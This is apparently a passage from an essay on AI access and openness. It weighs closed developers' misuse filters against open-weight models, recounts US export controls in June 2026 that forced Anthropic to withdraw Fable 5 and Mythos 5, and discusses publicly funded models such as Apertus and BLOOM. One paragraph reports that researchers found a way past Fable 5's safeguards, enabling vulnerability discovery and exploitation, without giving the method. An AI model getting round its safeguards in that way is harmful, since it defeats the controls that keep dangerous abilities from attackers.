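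The argument does show a tension between two claims closed developers make, that their filters prevent misuse and that open models are an adequate substitute for their own. The closer open models are to Claude in ability, the less a filter on Claude can prevent. A developer can make both claims if it applies them to different people. A bank may badly need six months to repair its network before criminals get a new ability, while a student can happily use an older open model. But the developer can't tell a penetration tester that the filter keeps a rare ability from criminals and also that she can easily get the same ability elsewhere.

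### The export controls of June 2026

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5, the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using it or Mythos 5. Anthropic said this forced it to withdraw both models from everyone. According to the company's account in Associated Press' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026), the department acted because researchers at Amazon, Anthropic's main cloud supplier, had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards that let the model find software vulnerabilities and potentially exploit them.

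The government lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 became widely available again, but Anthropic restored Mythos 5 only to US organisations that the government had approved. Shortly before, OpenAI had temporarily limited its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to approved customers at the administration's request.

The government ordered the exclusion of foreigners, so it would be unfair to count it among Anthropic's usage restrictions. American customers also lost access, although the order wasn't aimed at them. Anthropic presumably had no reliable way to tell which users were foreign nationals, especially at companies that employ people from many countries.

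However, Anthropic had chosen to keep the weights, which made it possible to switch the models off everywhere at once. This helps when someone finds a dangerous flaw, because a developer working on a repair can't withdraw copies that people have already downloaded.

The interruption probably did little damage. It lasted 18 days, customers had been using Fable 5 for only three days when it began, and it didn't affect older Claude models. It would have done much more harm to a hospital that had organised its work around one model for two years. The sensible precaution is to keep a second model ready, and an open-weight one is the best choice because neither its developer nor a foreign government can easily switch it off.

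Open weights give a country less independence than this suggests. Mozilla reports that eight of the ten models that handled the most text on OpenRouter in August had open weights, and seven of those eight were Chinese. If a French ministry moves from Claude to Moonshot's K3.1 Pro, it can keep that model, but it will depend on Moonshot for the next one. The Chinese government could forbid future releases. France would still need advanced chips, which are subject to export controls.

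### Publicly funded models

Governments could pay for a model and give it away. In Switzerland, a public consortium trained a national model, Apertus, on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and training code. None of the 16 releases in Mozilla's comparison offered as much. An earlier community project trained BLOOM on a French public supercomputer and published the model in 2022.

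A public model doesn't need to earn back its cost, so its makers have no commercial reason to add a no-competition clause or hide their methods. They can also serve people whom companies neglect, such as speakers of languages with few paying customers. Mozilla describes a project that does this without aiming for profit, though it isn't a national model. A New Zealand broadcaster builds speech models for te reo Māori under a licence that keeps the recordings with the communities that provided them.

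Keeping up with the frontier would be much harder. A government would have to pay for repeated expensive training runs, since a model that was competitive in January may be well behind by December. It would also have to compete for chips and engineers with companies that spend far more. Neither Apertus nor BLOOM has matched the best commercial models, and a public programme that promised to do so would probably disappoint.

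A more realistic aim is to guarantee everyone a good model that nobody can take away, even if it is a year old. Governments could train this model themselves, but they could also fund universities and libraries to run the best permissively licensed one, or pay a developer to publish the weights of an older model that no longer earns much. Paying for the weights resembles the lump sum that Heidi Williams suggested for Celera's genes. The developer would lose few sales, though its competitors might learn something from the weights.

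Public money wouldn't settle whether a particular model is safe to publish. A public body that trained a model able to break into company networks would have the same reason as Anthropic to keep the weights private, and would then have to decide who could use the model.
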